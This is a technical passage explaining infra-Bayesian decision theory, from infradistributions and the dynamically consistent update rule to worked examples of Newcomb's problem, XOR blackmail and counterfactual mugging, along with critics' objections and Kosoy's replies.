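An infradistribution must be closed and convex, like a credal set, and it must contain at least one member. It must also be normalised, meaning that E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1: a policy that certainly earns nothing is worth 0, and one that certainly earns the maximum is worth 1. Finally, it must contain everything that one could add without changing any lower expectation. If (μ, 0) is in the set, for example, then (μ, 0.2) must be in it too, because it is always worth 0.2 more and can never be the worst case. With this padding, two infradistributions differ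 only if they give some reward function different lower expectations. (The padding includes some measures with negative parts, each with an offset large enough to cover them. They never affect a decision, and Appel and Kosoy compare them to the negative probabilities that turn up midway through calculations in quantum mechanics.)

The set and its lower expectations therefore carry the same information. The function from rewards to expectations is linear for a probability distribution but concave for an infradistribution, so a blend of two rewards is worth at least the average of their separate values. In the earlier urn, for example, the tickets on red and black have lower expectations of 0.3 and 0.55, which average 0.425, but half a ticket of each pays 0.5 for certain. Appel and Kosoy proved a duality theorem that makes the match between sets and lower expectations exact. It states that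 every function that is concave, normalised, suitably continuous and never lower for a higher reward comes from exactly one infradistribution.

General infradistributions allow behaviour that credal sets do not. Kosoy has pointed out that if an agent's belief is a credal set and its reward is linear in money, it is always optimal to stake everything on a single bet or nothing at all. Now take an infradistribution generated by two a-measures: "certainly heads", with λ = 1 and b = 0, and "certainly tails", with λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The agent has half a coin and may stake any part *x* of it on heads at even odds. The two values are

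heads: 0.5 + *x*

tails: 0.5 × (0.5 − *x*) + 0.5 = 0.75 − *x*/2

The smaller of these is highest at *x* = 1/6, where both equal 2/3, so the agent stakes a third of its money.

A credal set can be read as the claim that the true distribution lies inside it. It is less obvious what fact about the world would make the infradistribution in this example correct. One reader of the original sequence worried that such sets merely rationalise a taste for caution. Kosoy answered by comparing what each kind of belief guarantees. A credal set guarantees the same minimum reward for every distribution inside it and nothing for those outside. A general infradistribution gives a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. In the example, the agent ends up with 2/3 of a coin if the result is heads and 1/3 if it is tails. This explains what such a belief does for the agent, but a designer still has to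 decide how much weaker the guarantee for tails should be.

### Mixtures with and without weights

An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls them classical and Knightian mixtures. In a classical mixture, each hypothesis has a prior weight. The mixture contains every a-measure formed by picking one a-measure from each hypothesis and averaging them with those weights. Its lower expectation is the weighted average of the hypotheses' lower expectations. A Knightian mixture has no weights. It is the union of the hypotheses' sets of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest of the hypotheses' lower expectations.

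In the earlier example, the machine's right arm pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 under one hypothesis and between 0.3 and 0.45 under another, while the left arm pays half the time. With equal weights, one pull on the right is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so an agent that cares only about this pull chooses the left arm. If the higher range has a weight of 3/4, the right arm is worth 0.525 and the agent chooses it. In the union of the two hypotheses, the right arm is worth 0.3, and evidence about which range is more plausible can affect the calculation only by changing the sets.

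The difference between a classical mixture and a union matters most for hypotheses under which the agent is doomed. Suppose that under one hypothesis a meteor strikes and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does. In a classical mixture with a weight of 5 per cent on the meteor, every policy keeps 95 per cent of the value it would otherwise have, so the agent ranks its policies as if the meteor did not exist. In a union, every policy has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If the agent could still earn 0.01 before the impact by saying goodbye to its friends, goodbyes would add only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to its score in the classical mixture, and it could usually gain more by doing something else. In the union, the agent would choose its policy based only on the goodbyes. An infra-Bayesian agent normally has a classical mixture of many hypotheses, each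 with Knightian uncertainty inside it, so it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked Kosoy why the agent should not average inside each hypothesis too. She replied that in an infinite space it is unclear what averaging over a convex set would mean, and that any average brings back the Bayesian's dependence on a correct prior. A mistake about one part of the world can then spoil what the agent learns about another part.

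For example, suppose that the even bits of a sequence are 1 with probability 0.6 and the odd bits are always 0. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. Under A, the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6 and the odd bits are fair. Under B, the even bits are fair and the odd bits are 0 with probability 2/3. Each even bit multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.02 on average, but each odd bit multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4/3. The agent becomes certain of B, even though B is wrong about the even bits, because B is less wrong than A about the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the odd bits are. The true distribution belongs to this set, so the lower expectation of a policy under this hypothesis is a valid lower bound on the policy's true expected reward.

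### The update rule

After an observation, let *L* be 1 on the histories that are still possible and 0 on the rest. Let *g* be the reward that the agent would have received on each excluded history, given what it planned to do there. The agent changes every a-measure in its belief as follows:

- It restricts the measure λμ to the histories where *L* = 1.
- It adds λE_μ[(1 − *L*)*g*], the expected reward of the excluded histories, to the offset b.

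The agent then renormalises. Let E(0) and E(1) be the lower expectations that the restricted set gives to earning 0 and earning 1 on all the remaining histories. The agent subtracts E(0) from every offset, then divides every measure and every offset by E(1) − E(0).

Appel and Kosoy designed the rule for dynamic consistency. This means that if one way of continuing looks better than another after an observation, then a plan that includes the better continuation also looked better at the start, all else being equal. The proof takes one line of algebra. If the agent goes on to earn *f* on the remaining histories, the restricted a-measure has the value

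λE_μ[*Lf*] + b + λE_μ[(1 − *L*)*g*] = λE_μ[*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*] + b

The right-hand side is the value, before the observation, of a plan that earns *f* if the observation occurs and *g* if it does not. The two sides are equal for every a-measure, so their minima over the set are equal too. Renormalising subtracts the same number from the value of every option and divides by the same positive number, so it does not change the ranking of the options.

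The scale and the offset are both necessary. Suppose an observation had probability 0.5 under distribution A and 0.01 under distribution B, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which distribution is correct. It can now choose option X, with an expected reward of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, or option Y, with 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. An agent that conditions each distribution separately finds a worst case of 0.2 for both options, and so ignores that A made the observation fifty times as likely. Scaling alone is worse. X is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under A and 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 under B, while Y is worth 0.1 and 0.008. B is the worst case for both options because its scaled values are so small, and the agent chooses Y.

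Suppose the agent would have earned 0.5 if it had observed something else. The offsets are then 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. X is worth 0.65 under A and 0.497 under B, while Y is worth 0.35 under A and 0.503 under B. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.497 for X and 0.35 for Y, and chooses X, which does well under A, the distribution that predicted the observation.

If the agent would have earned nothing elsewhere, both offsets are zero and it chooses Y after all. This follows from the maximin rule. If B is true, the agent earns nothing 99 per cent of the time, so a plan can raise the worst case only by doing better in the remaining 1 per cent.

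Kosoy told Filan that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had considered an equivalent update rule before she and Appel did. Their 1993 work describes beliefs as orderings of actions, without a-measures or concave functions. Kosoy has also questioned whether the update rule is necessary, since good learning algorithms seem more important to her in practice. An agent that could compute its whole policy in advance would never need to update.

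### An urn with three colours

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows the effect of the rule. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only that it is not yellow. The agent then bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is correct. Suppose first that the agent would have received 1 without betting if the ball had been yellow.

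Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans. "Bet black" pays if the ball is black or yellow. 60 of the 90 balls are always one of these colors, so this plan is worth 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. "Bet red" pays if the ball is red or yellow, so it guarantees only 1/3, its value if the urn holds no yellow balls. The agent plans to bet on black because that plan has the higher guaranteed value.

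Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions each distribution separately, the worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls, where its chance of winning is 0. The worst case for a bet on red is an urn with 60 black balls, where its chance is 1/3. The agent therefore abandons its plan and bets on red, even though the plan had already taken this information into account. Before the draw, it would have paid up to 1/3 to stop itself from changing its mind.

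With the offset rule, the agent keeps track of what yellow would have paid. The table gives the restricted measure, the offset and the value of each bet for three possible urns.

| Black balls | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of betting black | Value of betting red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

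If the urn has no black balls, a bet on black is certain to lose. But yellow was likely to be drawn from that urn and would have paid, so the offset is large. The lowest value is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. Renormalising changes nothing here, because the smallest offset is already 0 and a certain reward of 1 is already worth 1.

If yellow would have paid 0, all the offsets are zero. In the worst case, a bet on black is worth 0 and a bet on red is worth 1/3, so the agent chooses red, as it would have planned to. Since E(1) is 1/3, renormalising multiplies both values by 3, and the bet on red is now worth 1. This is the same value as a guaranteed coin, because in the urn without black balls, a ball that is not yellow must be red. The agent can still lose the bet if the urn contains black balls, so renormalised values rank options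 but are not chances of winning.

Suppose yellow would have paid *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 1. Planning to bet on black guarantees 2*y*/3 and planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent switches from red to black when *y* passes 1/2. If it can randomise unpredictably, its best plan is to bet on black with probability *y*, which guarantees (1 + *y*)/3. At *y* = 1/2, this raises its guarantee from 1/3 to 1/2. Appel and Kosoy mostly considered agents that do not randomise, because an agent cannot always count on a source of randomness that the rest of the world cannot predict.

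In all these cases the agent faces the same choice with the same information about the ball, including that it is not yellow. Only the payment for yellow differs, yet the right bet depends on it. This is why an infra-Bayesian agent behaves like an updateless one, keeping to the policy that was best under its prior while updating its beliefs at every step. The overview of the original sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, describes the approach as leading naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory. The offset is not enough for counterfactual mugging, where the payment after tails depends on the agent's choice after heads, so the hypotheses must include that dependence.

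### Plans for branches that did not happen

In the urn example, the reward in the excluded branch is a fixed payment. In other problems, it can depend on what the agent would have done there. Appel and Kosoy introduced their rule with an example of this kind. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has Knightian uncertainty about which. In the Copy environment, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse Heads environment, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

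The best plan is always to say "tails", which is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Naming the correct side is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only the present is indifferent, because each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that would have said "tails" after tails has offsets of 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent says "tails", as the best plan requires.

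But suppose the agent had foolishly committed to saying "heads" after tails. Its offsets would then be 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" after heads would be worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" would be worth 0 and 0.75. The agent should now say "heads". The best action after one observation can therefore depend on what the agent would do after another, so to update correctly, the agent needs to know its policy there and how it values the results. Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent cannot fully separate working out what to believe from consulting its goals.

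A reader of the original sequence asked why an agent that has seen heads should defer to its earlier self, since the earlier self preferred "tails" when it did not yet know how the coin would land, and the present agent does know. Kosoy replied that one could raise the same objection to Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's. She wants consistency because guarantees about learning, such as regret bounds, concern how well a policy does when evaluated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm that abandons its initial plan may lose them. She also accepts that an agent sometimes has reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning.

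Another reader doubted that dynamic consistency is worth its drawbacks for agents with limited computing power. Such agents sometimes have to revise their whole picture of the world, and arguments that inconsistent agents lose money usually assume that they return to a situation much like their starting point. Kosoy saw no need to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, though she expects practical algorithms to use simplified updates. Her case is strongest for a designer who chooses an agent's update rule in advance and wants the best guarantee from that point on, and weaker for someone who already knows that the coin landed heads and is deciding what to do now.

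### Bayes' rule as a special case

If a belief consists of a single distribution μ, apart from padding that never affects a decision, the update rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The belief starts as (μ, 0). Restricting the measure leaves a total mass of μ(*L*), the probability of the observation, and the offset becomes E_μ[(1 − *L*)*g*]. Renormalising subtracts E(0), which equals this offset, and divides by E(1) − E(0), which equals μ(*L*). The result is the ordinary conditional distribution with an offset of zero.

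If the urn is known to hold 30 balls of each colour, for example, red and black each have a weight of 1/3 after the agent learns "not yellow", and the offset is *y*/3. Subtracting *y*/3 and dividing by 2/3 gives each colour a probability of one half, whatever yellow would have paid. The offset of a single a-measure adds the same amount to every option. When there are several a-measures, their offsets may differ, and subtracting E(0) from all of them preserves those differences, which can change which a-measure is the worst case for a given bet. Aryal and colleagues treat recovering Bayes' rule as an important check on both the theory and their program.

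Weighted hypotheses also follow a version of Bayes' rule. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's E(1) − E(0), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. E(1) − E(0) is the probability of the observation for an ordinary distribution, and for an infradistribution it is the difference in worst-case value between doing as well as possible and as badly as possible from then on.

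Take the two ranges for the right arm again, with equal weights, and suppose a pull pays a coin. Let *c* be the total reward the agent would have earned if the pull had paid nothing. The factor for each hypothesis works out at

(1 − *c*) × lowest probability of a coin + *c* × highest probability of a coin

With *c* = 0 the factors are 0.6 and 0.3, and the weight of the higher range rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With *c* = 1 they are 0.8 and 0.45, and the weight rises to 0.64. The same coin therefore changes the weight by a slightly different amount depending on what the agent would have earned without it.

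A hypothesis's factor is zero if nothing the agent does from now on can change its worst-case value under that hypothesis. The agent then drops the hypothesis from the mixture, just as a Bayesian drops a hypothesis that gave the observation probability zero. If every factor is zero, the update fails because the agent would have to divide by zero.

### Losses, missing mass and contradiction

For problems with predictors, it is often easier to count losses than rewards. The conversion is

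loss = 1 − reward

so 0 is the best possible loss and 1 the worst. The worst case is now a maximum over the set instead of a minimum.

A contribution θ on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. A probability distribution is a contribution with a total of exactly 1. A supracontribution, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces as the step beyond credal sets, is a set of contributions that is closed and convex, contains the contribution that gives every outcome zero weight, and contains everything smaller than its members. The expected loss of a supracontribution Θ is

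max over θ in Θ of the sum of θ(*x*) × loss(*x*) over all outcomes *x*

Losses are never negative, so removing weight from a contribution can't raise its expected loss. Including all the smaller contributions therefore doesn't change the maximum expected loss, just as padding an infradistribution doesn't change the minimum.

Supracontributions fit into the same scheme as a-measures. If a contribution has total mass *m*, its expected loss is the sum of θ(*x*) × (1 − reward(*x*)). Subtracting this from 1 gives

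sum of θ(*x*) × reward(*x*) + (1 − *m*)

which is the value of an a-measure with scale *m* and offset 1 − *m*. The missing mass 1 − *m* therefore counts as if it earned the full reward of 1. The infradistribution from the betting example, with its full measure on heads and half measure on tails, has this form. Gelb describes supracontributions as fuzzy sets of distributions, to which a distribution can belong by degrees. The degree is the largest fraction of the distribution that the set contains. In the betting example, "certainly heads" belongs fully, "certainly tails" to degree 1/2, and a fair coin to degree 2/3.

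Missing mass is probability that belongs to no outcome. This differs from giving an outcome probability zero in an ordinary distribution, where the other outcomes still share all the probability. Missing mass can stand for a contradiction because a contradictory description applies to no possible world. The worst case over an empty set of possibilities is zero loss, so a fully contradictory hypothesis corresponds to the supracontribution whose only member is zero, and its expected loss is 0 for every policy. Similarly, in logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is true because there is no member to make it false.

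A contradiction may also affect only some of the mass. Suppose a supracontribution is generated by an ordinary distribution with an expected loss of 0.3 and a contribution in which half of the mass is missing and the other half falls on an outcome with loss 0.8. The contribution has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it is still the worst case. If 90 per cent of its mass were missing, its expected loss would be 0.08, and the ordinary distribution would be the worst case instead. An agent that rescaled the remaining mass to 1, as in Bayesian conditioning, would calculate a loss of 0.8 in both cases, as if no mass were missing.

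In a model of a predictor, probability mass can disappear whenever the agent acts against the forecast. A forecast that the agent would certainly prove wrong then has an expected loss of zero, so it cannot be the worst case if any other forecast would lead to a loss.

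## Three predictor problems worked through

Brittany Gelb uses missing probability mass to model a predictor in an otherwise ordinary environment. Her model allows any forecast and removes probability mass whenever the agent acts against the forecast, without describing how the predictor works. An agent that minimises its worst-case loss in this model takes one box in Newcomb's problem, refuses to pay in a blackmail problem where evidential decision theory pays, and pays in counterfactual mugging.

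### A predictor made from missing mass

Gelb starts with a function ν that describes the problem. It takes the policy the predictor expects and the observations so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Because the predictor is perfect, the agent follows the policy the predictor expects. The problem lasts for a fixed number of steps, and each possible history has a loss between 0 and 1. Gelb considers only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same observations. The best policy for ν is the one with the lowest expected loss when the predictor expects that policy.

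A reinforcement learner can't use ν as its environment, because ν depends on a whole policy, while an environment responds to actions. Gelb solves this by putting the policy into the hidden state of the world. Her model generalises the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of environment in which the agent's actions change a hidden state and the agent sees only an observation that depends on that state. In her version, the state consists of the policy the predictor has forecast and the observations so far in the current round. The agent sees the latest observation but never the forecast.

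The state changes as follows:

- At the start of a round, the forecast can be any policy. The initial belief is a supracontribution that contains every mixture of the possible forecasts, so the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which one the predictor made.
- If the agent takes the action that the forecast policy would take, ν gives the probabilities of the next observation, with the forecast as its policy.
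- If the agent takes any other action, all the mass in that state disappears, which stands for a contradiction.
- When the round ends, the forecast becomes completely open again and a new round starts.

A policy's worst-case loss is its highest total loss under any possible forecast. To compute the total for one forecast, we follow the policy through the round, drop the mass wherever the agent contradicts the forecast, and add up the losses on the mass that remains. Mixtures of forecasts never change the worst case, so we can ignore them.

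If the forecast is the agent's own policy, the agent never contradicts it, so no mass disappears and the total is the policy's real expected loss. The worst-case loss of a deterministic policy is therefore never lower than its real expected loss. It can be higher if some false forecast still produces a larger loss after the agent's contradictions have removed part of the mass, so one has to check the false forecasts in each problem.

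### The Nirvana trick

Appel and Kosoy had already found a way to model predictors in 2020, before they used missing mass. They took a problem that depends on the agent's policy and fixed the forecast to each possible policy in turn, which gave a family of ordinary environments that respond only to actions. They then added an imaginary outcome called Nirvana. An agent that acts against the forecast goes there immediately and receives infinite reward. Any chance of Nirvana makes an environment's expected reward infinite, so the worst case must be an environment whose forecast the agent is certain not to contradict.

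In another version of the trick, Nirvana gives only the highest ordinary reward, 1 at every step from then on, which is equivalent to zero loss. For a single round scored at the end, this gives the same results as missing mass. Over many rounds the results differ slightly, because missing mass also removes the losses from earlier rounds of the same history, while Nirvana leaves them in place.

Appel and Kosoy began with infinite reward because it covers more problems. If Nirvana is worth only 1, a false forecast can still determine the worst case when the agent is unlikely to reach the situation where it would contradict that forecast, or will reach it only in the distant future. But infinite reward fails if the agent randomises. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between one box and two has some chance of contradicting either forecast. Its expected reward would be infinite under both,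 so tossing the coin would seem better than any definite choice. This is one reason Appel and Kosoy used only deterministic policies. Their agents can still use a coin if "toss the coin and do what it says" is itself an action, but the hypotheses must then describe what the predictor knows about the coin.

The imaginary reward also has to fit the decision rule. One reader asked what would happen if contradicting a forecast were infinitely bad instead. Under the maximin rule, every policy would then be worth minus infinity, because every policy contradicts some forecast, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. But if the agent assumed the best case rather than the worst, it would ignore the infinitely bad environments and take one box in Newcomb's problem, just as it does with Nirvana and the maximin rule. So the agent takes one box because false forecasts are excluded,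 and it doesn't have to assume the worst to do so.

### Newcomb's problem

Gelb's version of Newcomb's problem has the same two boxes as before, but its predictor is never wrong. Getting $1,000,000 has a loss of 0, and getting $1,000 has a loss of 1. The other amounts, $1,001,000 and $0, would require a wrong prediction, so they don't need assigned losses.

Suppose the agent takes one box. If the forecast was "one box", the agent gets the million, so the loss is 0 and no mass disappears. If the forecast was "two boxes", the agent's choice contradicts it and all the mass disappears, so the loss is again 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.

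Now suppose the agent takes both boxes. If the forecast was "one box", all the mass disappears. If the forecast was "two boxes", the agent gets only $1,000 and the loss is 1. This correct forecast is the worst case, so the agent prefers to take one box.

By itself, Knightian uncertainty about the forecast would not produce this result. If mass never disappeared, a cautious agent would consider all four combinations of action and forecast. It would take both boxes, because that would guarantee at least $1,000, while taking one could leave it with nothing.

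The calculation also works for an agent that takes one box with probability *p*. If the forecast was "one box", the agent either gets the million or contradicts the forecast, and the loss is 0 either way. If the forecast was "two boxes", a share *p* of the mass disappears and the rest has a loss of 1. This gives

worst-case loss = max(0, (1 − *p*) × 1) = 1 − *p*

which is lowest when *p* = 1, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. A loss of 1 − *p* is also what the agent would expect if the predictor foresaw how each coin toss would land. Bell and colleagues studied a predictor that knows only the value of *p*, so their result that learners settle on two boxes doesn't conflict with this one.

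Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, while causal decision theory recommends both. Gelb points out that her model of this problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. A standard learner would do well there too, so Newcomb's problem alone is weak evidence for the new formalism.

### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict what the agent would do. He writes a letter that demands $1,000 and claims that exactly one of two things is true: either the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent will not pay. He sends the letter if and only if this claim is true. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term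 for exactly one of two statements being true.)

The agent's policy therefore affects how often it gets the letter, but not whether there are termites. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time, while an agent that would refuse gets it only when there are termites, the other 1 per cent.

Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to losing nothing, 0.001 to losing $1,000 and 1 to losing $1,000,000. The table shows the outcome for each combination of policy and forecast.

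| Agent's policy | Forecast | Missing mass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | 0.99 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

If the agent would pay, the correct forecast gives the worst case, a loss of 0.01099. If the agent would refuse, both forecasts give a loss of 0.01. Under the false forecast "pay", the blackmailer sends his letter whenever the house has no termites. The agent then refuses, and 99 per cent of the mass disappears. The remaining 1 per cent, in which there are termites and no letter, gives the same loss as the termites would under the correct forecast. The agent refuses because 0.01 is lower than 0.01099. In money, refusing costs an average of $10,000 a round and paying costs $10,990, which includes an average of $990 paid to the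 blackmailer.

An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter will pay. If she pays, she can infer that there are no termites and that she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that there are termites and that she will lose $1,000,000. But an agent disposed to pay gets the letter in 99 rounds out of 100, and has termites as often as anyone else. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. Causal decision theory therefore gives the better answer here, although evidential decision theory does so in Newcomb's problem.

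### Counterfactual mugging

Gelb's version of counterfactual mugging differs from the earlier one only in its prize, which is $10,000 instead of $1,000,000. The agent receives it after tails if it would have paid $100 after heads. To convert money into losses, Gelb uses

loss = 1 − (money + 100)/10,100

so winning $10,000 has a loss of 0, losing $100 has a loss of 1 and ending with nothing has a loss of about 0.990.

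| Agent's policy | Forecast | Missing mass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Pay | Refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 |
| Refuse | Pay | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 |

The correct forecast sets the worst case for both policies, and the agent pays because paying has a worst-case loss of 0.5, compared with 0.990 for not paying. For an agent that pays, the false forecast gives a loss of 0.495, just below the 0.5 from the correct one. Half of the false forecast's mass disappears when the coin lands heads and the agent unexpectedly pays. The 0.495 comes from the other half, in which the coin lands tails and the agent gets nothing.

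Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay after seeing heads, because by then paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. Functional and updateless decision theorists pay, because a policy of paying earns an average of $4,950 a round, while a policy of refusing earns nothing.

The infra-Bayesian agent still pays after it has seen heads, because the update rule carries over the losses from the tails branch. Under the forecast "pay", the agent would have won $10,000 after tails, so that branch contributes a loss of 0. Under "refuse", it would have received nothing, so the branch contributes 0.495. If the agent now pays, the total loss is 0.5 under "pay" and stays at 0.495 under "refuse", where the heads half of the mass disappears. The worst case is 0.5. If the agent refuses, that mass disappears under "pay" and the loss stays at 0, but under "refuse" another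 0.495 brings the total to 0.990, which is the worst case. These worst cases are the same as before the toss, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

It matters here that the policies are deterministic. Suppose the agent could pay with probability *p*. The loss would be 0.5*p* under the forecast "pay" and about 0.990 − 0.495*p* under "refuse". The larger of these is minimised when *p* is about 0.995, where both are about 0.4975. The agent would then seem to do slightly better by refusing once in every 200 times than by always paying, which has a loss of 0.5. But if the predictor can foresee each of those refusals, the agent's real expected loss is about 0.502, which is worse than always paying. The model understates the loss because a randomising agent has some chance of contradicting whichever deterministic forecast is made, so some of its probability mass is lost under every forecast.

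If the coin is biased and lands heads only 10 per cent of the time, the agent still pays but greatly underestimates how well it will do. Its real expected loss from paying is 0.1. But the false forecast "refuse" loses only 10 per cent of its mass and has a loss of 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891, which is the worst case. The agent pays because refusing has a higher worst-case loss, 0.990. Under infinite Nirvana, a 10 per cent chance of contradicting the forecast would be enough to exclude it. With missing mass, the problem shrinks over many rounds. If the forecast were "refuse" in every round, only 0.9ⁿ of the mass would survive *n* rounds, or about half a per cent after 50 rounds.

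### Whether the modeller put the answers in

One critic doubts that any of this helps explain how an agent should deal with a predictor. The modeller decides which combinations of action and forecast are impossible, gives them infinite reward, and then uses a rule that ignores anything with infinite reward. The modeller could just as well have crossed these combinations out. In the critic's view, the result only restates the modeller's assumptions, and adding an option just to ignore it makes the decision look less trivial than it is. The critic would be more impressed if the infinite reward arose naturally from the theory.

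Much of this is true of the calculations above. Gelb's function ν already contains everything needed to find the best policy. Evaluating ν for each policy and comparing the expected losses gives 0 against 1, 0.01 against 0.01099 and 0.5 against 0.990, without using sets of distributions, missing mass or a worst case. Choosing a policy this way is updateless decision theory. Appel made a similar admission in 2020 when introducing the problems that the framework could handle. He called his analysis of them "cheating, in a sense", because it assumed that the agent already had the correct hypothesis, and he thought it more interesting to ask whether an agent could learn one.

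However, the modeller does not specify the best policy. In XOR blackmail, ν describes when the blackmailer sends his letter, but not whether the agent should pay. The same construction gives the best policy in all three problems. Given the same facts, causal decision theory gives it only in XOR blackmail, and evidential decision theory gives it only in Newcomb's problem.

Crossing out the impossible cases also takes more care than the critic suggests. In Newcomb's problem, an agent contradicts a false forecast with certainty, so the modeller can remove the whole combination. In the other two problems, the agent contradicts a false forecast in only some branches. Suppose the modeller removes just those branches and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as Bayes' rule would. In XOR blackmail, an agent that refuses then has only one branch left under the forecast "pay", the one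 with termites and no letter. The worst-case loss from refusing rises from 0.01 to 1, so the agent pays the blackmailer. In counterfactual mugging, both policies have a worst-case loss of 0.990, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The modeller can avoid these errors by removing every forecast that the agent has any chance of contradicting, but this amounts to using ν directly.

Appel's later work partly meets the demand for a natural origin. He started with hypotheses about complete histories, including the agent's own actions, and asked what such a hypothesis implies if the agent takes a particular action. The obvious method is to update on that action, which removes every history in which the agent does something else. If no histories remain, the worst case is taken over an empty set and, as with a fully contradictory hypothesis, equals the best possible value. The rule that a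 contradiction earns the maximum reward therefore follows from the general definitions and doesn't have to be added for each problem. However, this doesn't show that the agent has discovered anything about predictors, because the modeller still has to supply a hypothesis in which forecasts and actions agree.

Another reader, commenting on the introduction, suspected that the infra-Bayesian approach was just evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts exactly like an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to worlds where the predictor is wrong. The introduction's author agreed about Newcomb's problem but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays after seeing heads and an evidential decision theorist refuses. The two also act differently in XOR blackmail.

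The suspicion is harder to dismiss if the evidential decision theorist chooses a complete policy before she observes anything. Choosing to refuse blackmail would then be evidence that she would rarely get a letter, and choosing to pay in counterfactual mugging would be evidence that she would win $10,000 after tails. She would make the best choice in all three problems, so they can't show whether the infra-Bayesian agent reasons like her or as functional decision theory describes.

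### Kosoy's reply about learning

Kosoy replied to the critic that Nirvana was a detail, since a vanishing transition can replace it. She disagreed more fundamentally about why Newcomb's problem and its relatives matter, which to her is that standard formal accounts of agents give answers to them that seem silly. She considered causal and evidential decision theory too simple to be worth testing, because they assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory requires. She preferred to compare learning agents. A classical reinforcement learner succeeds when it plays the original Newcomb's problem repeatedly, but it can fail to reach the best reward in other Newcomb-like games. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in any such game that meets a condition called pseudocausality, as all three problems here do. The critic accepted that the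 emphasis on learning was a real insight, but remained unpersuaded by the general approach.

The first half of Kosoy's claim holds for XOR blackmail. Take a learner that estimates the loss of each action after each observation, and suppose the blackmailer can foresee every action, including its experiments. After getting the letter, the learner loses $1,000 whenever it pays and $1,000,000 whenever it refuses, because then there are termites. It will therefore learn to pay, and from then on will get a letter in 99 per cent of rounds. As described earlier, the same kind of learner refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. So in two of the three problems, ordinary learners don't learn the best policy.

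The second half concerns an agent that has Gelb's model among its hypotheses. If it achieves low regret under that hypothesis, Gelb argues, it must come to follow the best policy. One can work out how low the regret has to be. Each round in which the agent follows the worse policy adds 1 to its loss in Newcomb's problem, about 0.490 in counterfactual mugging and 0.00099 in XOR blackmail. The share of rounds in which it follows the worse policy can therefore be no more than

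average regret per round ÷ extra loss per round

With an average regret of 0.0005, the agent takes both boxes in at most 0.05 per cent of rounds and refuses the mugger in at most about 0.1 per cent. But in half of all rounds it could still be following the policy of paying the blackmailer. The guarantee about blackmail is weak until regret is far below 0.001, because the policy of paying does only slightly worse than refusing.

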